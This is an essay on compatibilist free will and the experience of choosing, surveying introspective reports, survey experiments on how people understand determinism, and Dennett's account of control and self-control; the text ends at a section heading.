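# Compatibilist accounts of free will since Dennett and the experience of choosing

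## Determinism, free will and the experience of choosing

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume defended early versions of it. Philosophers now debate it mostly in connection with moral responsibility, asking whether anyone could deserve blame for an action whose sufficient causes existed before they were born. They have paid less attention to whether a compatibilist can account for what it is like to make a choice.

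*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) describes a parent who has the day off and is about to play soccer with her children, as she has been promising for days. Her phone buzzes. Liam is calling from work, where there is a big client meeting today, and the last time he called on her day off, she had to go in. She can press green to answer or red to decline. Most people in her place would feel that they could do either and that the choice was up to them.

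Suppose she presses red. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, a full description of the world a thousand years ago, plus the laws, logically entails that she presses red today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes determinism as the claim that the laws happen to be exceptionless, not probabilistic, and to cover everything, including human decisions. This is different from claiming that every event has a cause, since a cause may only make its effect likely. It also doesn't imply that anyone could predict what she will do. Physicists and philosophers still dispute whether quantum mechanics refutes determinism. Compatibilists need not believe determinism is true, because they claim only that free will could exist even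 if it were.

Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine). Some libertarians also believe in agent causation, in which the person, rather than any event or state in the person, causes a decision. Free will sceptics hold that we lack free will, or at least the kind that would make us deserve blame and praise. The older sceptics were "hard determinists", who reached that conclusion by affirming determinism. Few sceptics now rely on determinism, and some, such as Galen Strawson, argue that free will is impossible whether determinism is true or false.

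### Fatalism and bypassing

Much of what frightens people about determinism belongs to other ideas. One is fatalism, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever a person does. Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century hard determinist, described fatalism when he compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries forward whether or not he consents. If fatalism held for the phone call, the parent would end up at the client meeting whichever button she pressed.

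The notation of Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, helps to pin down the mistake. Let P₀ stand for the state of the world at some past time, L for the laws, P for the present state, and □ for "necessarily". Determinism is then

□[(P₀ & L) → P]

or, in words, necessarily, if the past and the laws are as they are, the present is as it is. The stricter sort of fatalist believes □P, that the present could not possibly have been different. To get there from determinism one has to add □P₀ and □L: the past had to be as it was, and so did the laws. Determinism supplies neither. With a slightly different past, in which she had made no promise to the children, the parent might well have pressed green.

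A subtler misreading of determinism is called bypassing. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, use the word for the belief that, under determinism, people's mental states play no part in causing their behaviour. If that were so, her thumb would go to red whatever she remembered, wanted or decided. But a deterministic causal chain can include a person's thoughts, and here it does. She presses red because she thinks of the promise, and she would have done something else if she had not thought of it. Leading incompatibilists, including Peter van Inwagen and Robert Kane, agree that determinism does not stop thinking from affecting what people do. Such misreadings are common. Nadelhoffer and his colleagues tested 585 participants, and 81% misread determinism either in one of these ways or by assuming that it allows some indeterminism.

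A worry remains after these corrections. Her deliberation made the difference, but that deliberation, including every consideration that came to mind and the weight she gave it, followed from how things already were. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether such deliberation is enough for free will.

### Leeway and source

The phenomenology of choosing is what choosing is like for the person doing it. Philosophers usually describe it as including a sense that one can do either thing and a sense that the decision comes from oneself. In *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026) treat the first as an experience of leeway freedom, which is being able to do something other than what one does, and the second as an experience of source freedom, which is being the one from whom the decision or action comes.

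Timothy O'Connor, a defender of agent causation, gives a description that contains both, and Honma and colleagues quote it at length. He is deciding whether to take a walk on a cool autumn evening, and he is aware of various motives for going and for doing something else. Some conceivable courses of action are not real possibilities for him, given his mood and long-standing intentions, but the choice among the rest seems to be up to him. The decision does not feel like the "mere vector sum" of the forces at work on him. He feels that he brings it about, "in a way not prefigured by what has gone before". This is a fairly modest report, since O'Connor feels that his choice is open only within limits set by his own character.

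For each sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out a separate argument that determinism rules out free will. The leeway argument is that to control what I do, I must be able to select among alternatives, as at a fork in a path. But if determinism is true, only one future is possible given the actual past and the laws of nature, so there is no fork. The source argument starts from the difference between reaching for a cup of coffee, which I do, and the beating of my heart, which merely happens in me. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for my reaching were in place before I was born, so although I help produce the action, it does not ultimately begin with me.

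A reply to one of these arguments need not answer the other. Many compatibilists, persuaded by cases Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969, no longer think moral responsibility requires leeway and defend only a kind of source freedom. That may be enough for responsibility, but it doesn't support the parent's impression that she could press either button.

### With everything else the same?

Introspective reports of the experience of choosing conflict, and *The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) collects several of them. In 1951, the libertarian C. A. Campbell told his readers that each must make the experiment for himself, and reported that it lay with him "quite absolutely" which of two "genuinely open possibilities" he adopted. John Searle wrote in 1984 that people who attend to their ordinary actions will sense that they could be "doing something else" at that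 very moment, with all other conditions unchanged. O'Connor likewise finds that he "could have, in an unconditional sense, decided differently".

According to these philosophers, the parent feels that she could go either way even given the promise, the dread of Liam's name on the screen, and everything else true of her and her surroundings up to the moment she decides. This experience has what philosophers call libertarian content, meaning that it is accurate only if earlier causes do not determine the choice.

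John Stuart Mill looked in himself for a feeling that he could have chosen one course while preferring the other, and did not find it. In his book on the philosopher Sir William Hamilton, he wrote that he felt only that "I could have chosen the other course if I had preferred it". A man who decides against murder may be conscious that he could have committed it, but only in the sense that he would have done so had the desire been stronger than his horror of the crime. When we imagine having acted otherwise, Mill wrote, "we always suppose a difference in the antecedents", such as knowing something we did not know, or wanting something more or less than we did. Adolf Grünbaum gave much the same answer in 1952, though he attributed it to "the determinist". On this account, we learn from the feeling only that we were able "to act in accord with our strongest desire", and that we could have acted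 differently if another motive had prevailed. That experience can be entirely accurate even if determinism is true.

A reviewer challenged Mill immediately in *Mr. J. S. Mill on Free-Will and Necessity*, published in The Spectator in June 1865. He quoted the passage and asked what "preferred" meant in it. If it meant "chosen", Mill was saying only that he could have chosen the other course if he had chosen it, which is a truism. If it meant "more strongly desired", the report was false to moral experience, in which the will fights the drift of desire as a strong swimmer fights the tide. The reviewer granted that weak men excuse themselves by imagining different circumstances, but he thought an honest man who has done wrong tells himself that, with nothing different in him or in what he knew, "I might have willed it otherwise, and would not".

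Introspection seems unlikely to settle this dispute. Mill counted conscience as a desire to do right, so whenever duty beat temptation he concluded that the stronger desire had won. His reviewer, who counted conscience as a kind of perception, concluded that the will had overcome desire. The two men may have felt exactly the same thing. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that philosophers generally interpret their own experience through the theories they already hold, then assume that everyone else would report the same. Keith Lehrer, who sided with Campbell, wrote that he "cannot believe that others do not find the same". Nahmias and colleagues therefore propose asking people who have no theory to defend.

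The two camps may also be describing different moments. Mill and Grünbaum mostly describe looking back at a choice and imagining that it had gone another way. Campbell describes facing the choice, and Searle describes being in the middle of an action. When the parent thinks back that evening on the call, she might well imagine that her motives had been different, even if she imagined no such difference while the phone was buzzing. If so, Mill could be right about hindsight without contradicting Campbell.

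Searle returned to the subject in a lecture, *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will* (2010). He said that people feel a gap between their reasons and their decision, another between the decision and actually starting, and, in a long undertaking such as learning French, a third between starting and keeping at it. They feel no such gap in perception. Someone who looks at an object close up in broad daylight does not feel that what she sees is up to her. Compatibilists can accept that people do not sense their decisions as causally fixed, because people may simply fail to notice the causes that determine them. They have more trouble with Searle's further claim that someone who chooses one thing knows, or seems to know, that she could have chosen the other with all else the same. Searle did not treat this experience as proof of anything, and he left open whether the felt gap matches a real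 gap in the causes.

### The puzzle for compatibilists

Grant Campbell and Searle their description for the moment. A short argument then follows.

1. Choosing feels undetermined. To the person who chooses, more than one option seems open, with everything up to that moment just as it is.
2. If determinism is true, that feeling is false.
3. So, if determinism is true, people are under an illusion whenever they choose.

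This does not yet refute compatibilism, which is a thesis about free will and not about feelings. For this argument to succeed, an incompatibilist must add that free will is the very thing people feel they have. There is some reason to accept that. Deery and Nahmias think it plausible that we get our idea of free will partly from our own experience of exercising it, and if so, a theory that ignores the experience may be about something other than free will. They also think that in one respect the experience matters more than responsibility does. Most philosophers accept that people can be morally responsible in several senses even if determinism is true, and disagree mainly about whether anyone deserves retribution, whereas an illusion about choosing would affect nearly all of waking life.

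Compatibilists can deny premise 1, as Mill and Grünbaum do, but they must then explain why Campbell, Searle, O'Connor and many others say otherwise. Terry Horgan concedes that people are inclined to judge their experience to be libertarian, but argues that they misjudge it. Alternatively, compatibilists can deny premise 2, although this looks at first like denying a definition. Oisín Deery does so by arguing, on the model of colour vision, that an experience can fail one standard of accuracy and still meet a less exacting one. The difficulty is finding a second standard that does not seem ad hoc.

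The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and keep free will anyway. On this view, people are free in every way that matters for responsibility, but they are wrong about what their freedom is like. Searle brings out how odd that would be. Someone who became convinced that colours are an illusion could arrange her life to fit the belief. But a diner who has to choose between the pork and the veal cannot tell the waiter that she is a determinist and will just wait and see what she decides. Even if she refused to choose, she would take herself to be free in refusing, so the illusion, if it is one, comes back with every choice. Libertarians face a similar problem, because determinism might be false and the experience still inaccurate, if the indeterminism occurred in the wrong place or at the wrong time to affect decisions.

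Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) changed the question for compatibilists. Mill had asked whether people have the freedom they seem to feel. *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984) asks which kinds of freedom anyone has good reason to want, and whether determinism would take those away. The ability to decide differently with every belief, desire and reason unchanged might not be one of them. Dennett's model of a free act was Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other", in which Luther disclaims that ability. Dennett also doubted that the experience of deciding shows how decisions are made. A decision, he wrote, bubbles up into consciousness from somewhere we cannot see: "We do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival." On his account, people then infer an act of deciding, and a self who performed it, because their theory of themselves requires one. If he is right,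 Campbell's report is good evidence of how choosing seems to Campbell but poor evidence of what happened when he chose. A theory would then have to explain why choosing seems that way, much as astronomy explains why the sun seems to rise. Campbell's sympathisers can answer that they wanted the absolute kind of freedom all along, and Dennett then has to persuade them that they would lose nothing without it.

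## What people report when they choose

Most experiments on free will ask people to judge somebody else, such as a man who robs a bank in a deterministic universe. Honma and colleagues reviewed the research in February 2026 and found few experiments that ask people about their own experience of deciding. Those experiments are small, and their results conflict.

### Six people and eight liquids

In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published *Phenomenology of Acts of Choice*, a study that later researchers ignored until Nahmias and colleagues took it up. Her six subjects, including Wells herself, were trained in introspection. They learned the tastes of eight liquids, each with a nonsense name. Over hundreds of trials, they chose one of two liquids to drink and immediately described everything they had noticed in themselves between seeing the pair and choosing.

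Most of the descriptions sound passive, with thoughts and desires arriving and a choice following. One subject reported that "Ziv seemed to be attracting me rather than my determining it". Another, choosing between two about equally nasty liquids, reported a feeling of strain and concluded, "I accepted rather than chose". Evenly matched pairs tended to produce displeasure and confusion, and in one report "a great feeling of impotence". Subjects felt more in control when they could tell which liquid they wanted. These descriptions differ sharply from that of C. A. Campbell, who found that the choice was absolutely up to him.

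The reports changed later in the series. The subjects had said that they were missing something in the choice, and after Wells told them to watch for it, they soon began mentioning the self. One chose a liquid "with a strong consciousness of action". They knew these terms from earlier introspective studies, whose conclusions Wells was defending. She compared her subjects to beginners at a microscope, who overlook objects that a practised observer sees plainly. Nahmias and colleagues doubt the comparison because the objects on a slide are there whether or not anyone can pick them out, whereas people who learn a theory may start to have experiences they did not have before. Wells's later trials might have either uncovered or created a sense of being the source of one's choices.

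### "I could have chosen otherwise"

Nahmias and colleagues wanted subjects without a theory to defend, so they surveyed 96 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes that had not yet covered free will. Each student imagined having made a tough decision between two alternatives and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and then picked the statement that best captured the thought. The libertarian option was that they could have chosen otherwise "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same". The compatibilist option was that they could have done so "only if something had been different", for instance if other considerations had come to mind. Sixty-two percent of the students chose the compatibilist option, 35% chose the libertarian one, and 3% chose neither.

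A majority of the class agreed with Mill, but a third agreed with Campbell, which is a problem for anyone who writes about "our" experience of choosing as if everyone shared it. Libertarians can also argue that the "something" the majority said had to be different may have been under the student's control, such as how much weight to give a reason. Nahmias and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that compatibilists may wonder whether people feel any control over which reasons occur to them.

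The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin claimed that when he misses a short putt and says he could have holed it, he is talking about conditions "as they precisely were". In a smaller survey, 33 people imagined missing such a putt, and eight of them (24%) agreed with him. Another 43% meant that they could have made it only if something had been different, and 24% meant that they sometimes make putts like that and sometimes miss. The sample was small, and because putting is a matter of skill, the result bears more on the word "could" than on the experience of deciding.

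Both surveys relied on imagined or remembered events. To study choices as people made them, Nahmias and colleagues borrowed a method from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in which subjects say their thoughts aloud as they have them, without explaining them. Twelve people read descriptions of three apartments and chose one as if they were going to live there the next year. They said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", or complained that five miles was too far from campus. None of them mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice.

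I would not expect people to mention that they could choose either option. Someone comparing apartments has about as little reason to say "and I could pick either" as to say that she is sitting down. Nahmias and colleagues allow that the experience may be too faint or too familiar for people to mention. Most of the twelve people also found their decision easy, and a libertarian would look for the experience in hard decisions.

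### Teaching people determinism first

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, made four objections to the survey of 96 students. Nahmias and colleagues had supplied the thought "I could have chosen otherwise", so some students may have recalled decisions that never felt open to them. The question was about a past decision, so the students could no longer examine the experience itself. It was also about tough decisions, and people sometimes say "I could not have done otherwise" to express commitment. Martin Luther, for example, might have picked the compatibilist answer because only different reasons would have moved him, yet still felt that whether to recant was up to him. Finally, nobody had checked how the students understood "exactly the same".

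Deery and colleagues recruited participants online for a study with three steps. Participants first considered a simple choice and rated whether it felt as if they could take either option, on a scale from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). Only those who answered 5 or more continued.

They then learned about determinism under the name "causal completeness", which Deery and colleagues chose to avoid unwanted associations. Participants read that if we could replay the whole past up to the day Mount St Helens erupted, it would erupt again. They also read that if we could replay everything up to Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate, including what was going through Obama's mind, he would choose Biden again. Participants then answered two true-or-false questions. The first, whether the volcano would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused it in the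 story, was meant to catch people who confused determinism with fatalism. The second was meant to catch people who took determinism to be weaker than it is. Anyone who answered wrongly received an explanation and a second, similar question, and those who failed again did not continue.

In the last step, participants rated a statement about what would follow if causal completeness were true. A rating above 4 counted as incompatibilist, except in the final row of the table, where participants rated a statement about knowledge.

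| The choice | If causal completeness is true… | People | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as happening now | the decision felt to me in a mistaken way | 27 | 4.93 |
| The same, imagined as many years ago | I was mistaken to say I could have gone the other way | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, imagined | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 35 | 5.60 |
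| The same, with real money | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real money for trees or for children with cancer | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 40 | 5.85 |
| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which pays a bonus | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 41 | 5.34 |
| The same buttons | I knew which one paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

Five groups rated how it felt to be able to choose either option before anyone had mentioned determinism. Of the 214 people in these groups, 195 (91%) agreed that the options felt open.

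After the training, most participants judged that determinism would make the feeling, or the claim, wrong. Whether the choice was real or imagined made no significant difference, and neither did its moral weight. Hindsight also made no significant difference, although Deery and colleagues had predicted that it would. If anything, participants who looked back on the sled ride were slightly more incompatibilist than those who imagined steering it. This counts against the idea that Mill was right about looking back on a choice and Campbell about the moment of choosing.

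Confusion about determinism doesn't seem to explain the result either. If it did, we would expect the people who had needed correction to give stronger incompatibilist ratings than those who had understood at once. In two of the groups they gave weaker ones (4.82 against 5.96, and 4.25 against 5.60), though only twelve and eight people had needed correction in those groups, and the other groups showed no such difference.

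I have more doubts about the wording. In the sled experiment, participants rated whether, given determinism, "there is something mistaken about how that decision felt to me". Deery and colleagues later replaced this with "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I did", because they worried that some participants would take the original to mean that they were wrong about how the decision had felt. But participants had just learned that, under causal completeness, a decision has to happen, so they could agree with the new statement by repeating the lesson, without consulting their experience. Two reviewers also worried that "couldn't" in the question and "can" in the description of the feeling might have different senses. Deery and colleagues replied that the sled experiment used different language and gave the same result. It did, but its two means were the lowest of the six incompatibilist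 means. Much therefore depends on an imagined sled ride and, for the feeling itself, on 27 people whose average was less than a point above the middle of the scale.

Honma and colleagues add that the final question always came after the lesson. Participants reported the feeling of openness before they had heard of determinism, but they interpreted it afterwards, when they may have been too uneasy about determinism to give a compatibilist answer. (Terry Horgan thinks that merely raising the question pushes people towards a stricter standard of freedom.)

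### The bonus button

Some compatibilists think that when a person feels able to choose either option, her feeling reflects what she knows and believes. An option is epistemically open to someone when nothing she knows or believes rules out her taking it. Both options can be open in this sense even if determinism is true and she will take only one of them.

Deery and colleagues designed their last experiment to test the view that the feeling of being able to choose either option is simply ignorance. Participants saw two buttons, H and V, and learned that one of them would earn five cents. One group rated whether it felt as if they could choose either button, and then whether determinism would mean that they couldn't really have chosen differently. Their mean on the second question was 5.34. The other group agreed that they didn't know for sure which was the bonus button, and then rated whether,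 if determinism is true, they had known all along. Their mean was 2.66. Deery and colleagues concluded that people think determinism is consistent with their ignorance but not with their ability to choose either button. If so, the feeling of ability cannot simply be ignorance.

The comparison is inconclusive because, as Honma and colleagues point out, the second group answered a question about the wrong kind of ignorance. On the compatibilist view, people who are deliberating do not know which option they will choose, though they may know everything about the options themselves. The parent whose phone is buzzing may know exactly what will happen if she answers and still not know whether she will. Someone in the experiment could likewise have already settled on H and still be wondering whether H paid.

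A better experiment would ask people whether they feel uncertain which button they will press. I suspect that most would again say determinism is consistent with their uncertainty, and the gap between the two groups would remain. That would show that people don't equate the feeling of being able to choose with ignorance, but the feeling might still come from ignorance without their realising it. Oisín Deery later proposed an explanation of roughly this kind, based on how people mentally simulate their options.

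### Do participants understand determinism?

Most participants in the two experiments by Nadelhoffer and colleagues misread determinism, and the first experiment shows that a simple comprehension check achieves little. Participants read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries. All 292 people in the final sample had correctly answered a true-or-false question about this. Nadelhoffer and colleagues then divided them into three groups and gave each group four statements expressing one kind of error.

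One group read statements about bypassing, such as that John would have had the fries no matter what he wanted or believed, and 98% agreed with at least one. A second group read fatalist statements, and 95% agreed with at least one. The third group read statements that imply indeterminism, such as that people's decisions could have been different even if everything leading up to them had been the same, and 67% agreed with at least one.

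Agreeing with one statement out of four is a harsh test of misunderstanding, and I don't think every statement is clearly an error. One statement meant to detect bypassing was that it's not up to John whether to eat fries, and an incompatibilist who understood determinism might agree. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues counted only people whose average answer across the four statements was on the mistaken side, the figures fell to 91%, 90% and 57%, which are still majorities.

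These misunderstandings affect the two studies of experience differently. The survey by Nahmias and colleagues never mentioned determinism, so the students didn't need to understand it, but they did need to imagine a choice with everything held fixed. The 67% suggests that many people find this hard. The study by Deery and colleagues did depend on participants understanding determinism. Its training was much more thorough than a single question, but participants could still pass by guessing. If the second-chance questions were also true-or-false, someone guessing at random would pass each part three times in four, and both parts more than half the time. Neither question tested for bypassing. A participant who believed that determinism makes her thoughts irrelevant would have an extra reason to say that it conflicts with her experience, while one who still assumed some indeterminism would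 have a reason to see no conflict.

It is also unclear how stable such answers are. In a comment on the Experimental Philosophy Blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Samuel Murray, one of Nadelhoffer's co-authors, wrote that people tend to answer questions about determinism inconsistently. If so, an average of 5 on one question may not reflect a settled view.

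### Close calls and confident choices

Libertarians and compatibilists also tend to have different kinds of choices in mind. A choice is a close call if the options still seem evenly balanced when the person decides, and confident if one option clearly seems best.

Several libertarians locate free will in close decisions, where the reasons on each side are nearly balanced. Peter van Inwagen thinks people exercise it only rarely, when duty or long-term interest conflicts with desire, or when they have to choose between values they cannot measure against each other. Robert Kane holds that the choices by which people form their own characters must be close ones, made when "there is a tension and uncertainty in our minds about what to do". This emphasis makes sense for libertarians, because the ability to choose either way with all one's reasons unchanged looks attractive mainly when the reasons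 are balanced.

Compatibilists usually prefer confident choices, since they think people are most in control once they have deliberated and know what they want to do. Susan Wolf wrote that, for someone who can choose for good reasons, the ability to choose otherwise is "a very strange ability to want". Dennett thought that if van Inwagen's argument implied that free will was rare, this was a reason to reject the argument, because people act freely in ordinary situations all the time. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who named van Inwagen's position "restrictivism", replied that serious conflicts are common.

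Honma and colleagues think that researchers who study only serious deliberation will miss much of free will if people also exercise it in easy choices.

The older evidence suggests that confident choices feel freer. Wells's subjects felt more in control of them. In psychological research from the 1970s, people attributed more freedom to someone who acted on a clear preference than to someone who chose between two nearly equal options, although they were judging other people and not reporting their own experience. In *The Psychology of Human Freedom* (1988), Malcolm Westcott had people rate how free they themselves felt in seven kinds of situation. They gave the lowest rating to having to decide between two important, apparently equal choices. When they described feeling unfree, they most often mentioned external obstacles, then a vague unpleasantness, then conflict and indecision.

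Nahmias and colleagues read Westcott's results as support for compatibilists. I am less sure, because the highest ratings went to working towards a long-term goal, exercising a skill, and having no responsibilities. The last of these sounds like a description of leisure and has little to do with how people make decisions.

Later experiments strengthen the suspicion that people who say they feel free are often reporting that things are going well. Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister (2015), in *The experience of freedom in decisions*, ran six experiments to test whether the feeling of freedom depends on how people choose, as philosophical theories would suggest, or on whether they get or expect a good outcome. The results heavily favoured the second explanation. Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, summarise what appears to be the same work by saying that easy choices and good consequences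 predicted the feeling of freedom, while complex and finely balanced choices did not. This is awkward for libertarians whose accounts rely on finely balanced choices, but it gives compatibilists little support either, because they think freedom consists in some kind of control, not in getting a good result.

Lau and Hiemisch also describe a study that I find more informative, because it separates two things people might mean by feeling free. As the conflict in a decision increased, participants judged the decision to be more open, less predictable and more self-determined, in the sense that the person had to work it out for herself, but the feeling of freedom decreased. Kane may therefore be right that close calls seem more open, and Wolf may be right that confident choices feel freer.

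The incompatibilist's premise is that free will is the very thing people feel they have when they choose. If people feel least free when their options seem most open, the incompatibilist must mean the sense of openness, not what people ordinarily call feeling free. That position is defensible, since the parent with the buzzing phone may well feel that she could press either button, even though she would hardly say she feels free with Liam on the line and her children waiting outside. But the incompatibilist then needs a further argument for calling the openness free will.

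Compatibilists don't have to prefer confident choices. Lau and Hiemisch hold that a decision is freer when its options are finely balanced and the person reflects on it, is rational, and has good self-control. Their example is someone who must choose between giving a keynote at a conference and going sailing with a friend she has long missed. They say this account is compatible with determinism because a person's motives can be finely balanced even if her decision is determined.

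### How far to trust the reports

Suppose that someone ran a better experiment, with well-trained participants and better questions. Honma and colleagues think that several difficulties would remain.

People may differ in how choosing feels to them, as the 96 students did. About one in eleven of the participants who rated their feeling of ability did not report that both options felt open. The same person's experience may also vary from one occasion to another. If so, choosing does not always feel undetermined, though it might for some people some of the time, and compatibilists have less to explain. Deery and Nahmias, who had led the two opposing studies, later wrote together that the evidence "appears to cut both ways". They agreed that compatibilists must explain libertarian reports to the extent that people give them.

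A person's theory of free will may also influence her experience of choosing. A philosopher who becomes convinced that free will requires indeterminism may start to experience her choices as undetermined. If she then cites that experience in support of the theory, she is arguing in a circle, or at best adding no new evidence. Asking people who aren't philosophers only partly solves the problem, because they have theories too. Nahmias and colleagues mention religious and scientific beliefs as possible influences. Deery and colleagues suggest that people who judge their choices to be undetermined may come to experience them that way.

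People may also be unable to describe the experience in enough detail. Honma and colleagues observe that most people can tell they are tasting coffee and not apple juice, but few can describe the finer points of the flavour. Similarly, people may know that an option feels open without knowing whether it feels open with the entire past held fixed. Richard Holton suggests that they may correctly notice that their beliefs, desires and intentions don't settle the choice, but wrongly conclude that nothing settles it.

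Some philosophers go further and doubt that experience could contain anything as sophisticated as "with all earlier conditions the same". If they are right, the students on both sides of the 2004 survey were reporting their beliefs about choosing, and the survey gave no evidence of how it feels. I don't think the evidence rules this out. Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgements are still some evidence of what they experience, and that anyone who thinks the judgements are systematically wrong should give a positive reason. This seems fair for a simple report, such as that both options felt open. It is less convincing for a claim about the whole history of the universe, which few people consider when choosing a charity.

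### The sense that the decision is mine

These experiments tested leeway freedom and, as Honma and colleagues note, left open how ordinary people experience source freedom. Benjamin Libet's experiments don't answer that question either, since he asked people when they became aware of wanting to move, not what deciding was like.

For now, the closest evidence comes from Wells's six subjects and the twelve people who chose apartments. Most of what they said suggests that reasons and desires came to mind and a choice followed. That fits a compatibilist account of source freedom, in which a person's decision is their own because it comes from what they want and believe. But Wells's subjects eventually reported something beyond this, and the apartment study could easily have missed it.

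Researchers could adapt Deery and colleagues' method by asking people, during a real choice, whether the decision seems to come from them, and later asking whether determinism would make that impression mistaken. It would be harder to test whether people experience themselves as causing the decision over and above their wants and beliefs, as agent causation requires, because many people may never have drawn that distinction. The training would also have to deal with bypassing, which Deery and colleagues did not test for. Someone who thinks determinism makes her wants and beliefs irrelevant will naturally say that her decisions don't come from her if determinism is true.

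## Freedom as control of oneself

Dennett thought that people confuse controlling with causing when they fear that determinism would take away control of their decisions. If the state of the world a thousand years ago fixed what the parent would do with her phone, the distant past seems to be in control instead of her. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett defined control as a relation: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. So a controller has to want something, or at least have a state that works like a want, and be able to produce different states in B when its wants differ.

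### Causing and controlling

A thermostat only just counts as controlling a boiler. Its setting, say 20 degrees, works like a want, a thermometer measures how far the room is from that setting, and a switch turns the boiler on or off. A cold front may be the main reason the boiler ran all night, but it doesn't control the boiler, because it has nothing like a want about what the boiler does. Control also has limits. If someone leaves the windows open in January, the thermostat still controls the boiler but no longer controls the temperature.

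The person holding the transmitter of a radio-controlled aeroplane controls it because she can make it do what she wants within its normal range of states, such as climb, bank or land. A gust of wind moves the plane without controlling it, and she keeps control only by seeing the gust's effect and correcting for it. If the plane flies out of range, its movements still have causes, including her last command, but nobody controls it any more. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett's 2019 Amherst Lecture, draws the same distinction between causing and controlling by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes the cannonball to fly where it does, but she can't correct for a change in the wind once the ball has left the barrel.

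A person can be both controller and controlled. The parent wants to stay with her children, and she may know that she tends to give in once she hears Liam's voice. She can decline his call by pressing red, or she could have left the phone in a drawer that morning. Either action drives her into the state she wants. Liam would like to drive her into a different one, and if he could always get her to come in just by calling, he would control her to that extent. The past does not control her in this way, because it has no aims and receives no information about what she does. In an exchange with the free will sceptic Gregg Caruso, excerpted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), Dennett said that to control you, your past "would have to be able to monitor feedback about your behaviour" and adjust what it did next. He added that a roughly normal past contains the causes that made you able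 to control yourself.

This shows that the past doesn't control her, but not that she controls herself. Nothing controls an avalanche, including the avalanche itself. It is also unclear whether control requires feedback. Feedback makes up for what a controller doesn't know, and an engineer who knew every gust that would come could programme a whole flight before take-off and get exactly the landing she wanted. By the definition in *Elbow Room*, she would control the plane without looking at it again. As far as anyone knows, nobody planned our lives in this way, but in some of the hardest cases for Dennett, someone has planned a person's life.

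### The wasp and the bridge player

To show what self-control adds, Dennett described a creature that lacks it, the digger wasp *Sphex*. He took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain in 1963. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, apparently as a precaution, and then comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In Wooldridge's account, one wasp did this forty times. She responds to where the cricket is, but she never notices that she has just checked the burrow and that checking it again doesn't help.

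The wasp may be less rigid than its reputation suggests. Fred Keijzer, a philosopher who traced the story back to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, reported in 2013 that the observations had always been mixed, and that some wasps give up checking after a few rounds. Dennett's contrast doesn't depend on the wasp, though. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), he made a similar one with a robotic doll that plays bridge and always plays the highest card it holds in the suit. A human player who thoughtlessly plays her ace may make the same move, but unlike the doll, she could have played the six if she had noticed a reason to. Dennett called this responsiveness to reasons "not a perfect ability, but a reliable ability". People have it to different degrees, and someone so bad at bridge that she never sees the point of playing low has less freedom at the card table.

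A cleverer observer might catch people in loops like the wasp's. Dennett accepted that people have blind spots and weak wills, but unlike the wasp, they can look for these faults and plan around them. He counted the self-control they gain this way as partly their own achievement.

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and later work, Dennett described this ability in terms of degrees of freedom. In engineering, a degree of freedom is an independent way in which a system can vary. A robot arm with only a hinged elbow has one, and adding a wrist that turns gives it a second, which then must be controlled. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that "a degree of freedom is an opportunity for control." In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he suggested that invertebrates may have no degrees of freedom beyond feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating and a few others. A person can close her eyes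 and imagine climbing a rope with a wastebasket over her head. Dennett was not sure that a captive chimpanzee could combine baskets and ropes in its imagination like this, even if it was familiar with both.

More degrees of freedom also give a person more to manage. Someone who can think about almost anything can, for example, think about having another cigarette. Much of self-control therefore consists of closing off options in advance, such as by making a promise or getting rid of every sweet in the house. Other people can exploit the same flexibility, so the Amherst Lecture describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability and recommends keeping one's thinking private from would-be manipulators. Dennett told Cashin-Garbutt in *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* that free will has to do with control and nothing to do with physics, and that autonomy comes in many degrees.

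### Whose wants, and which process?

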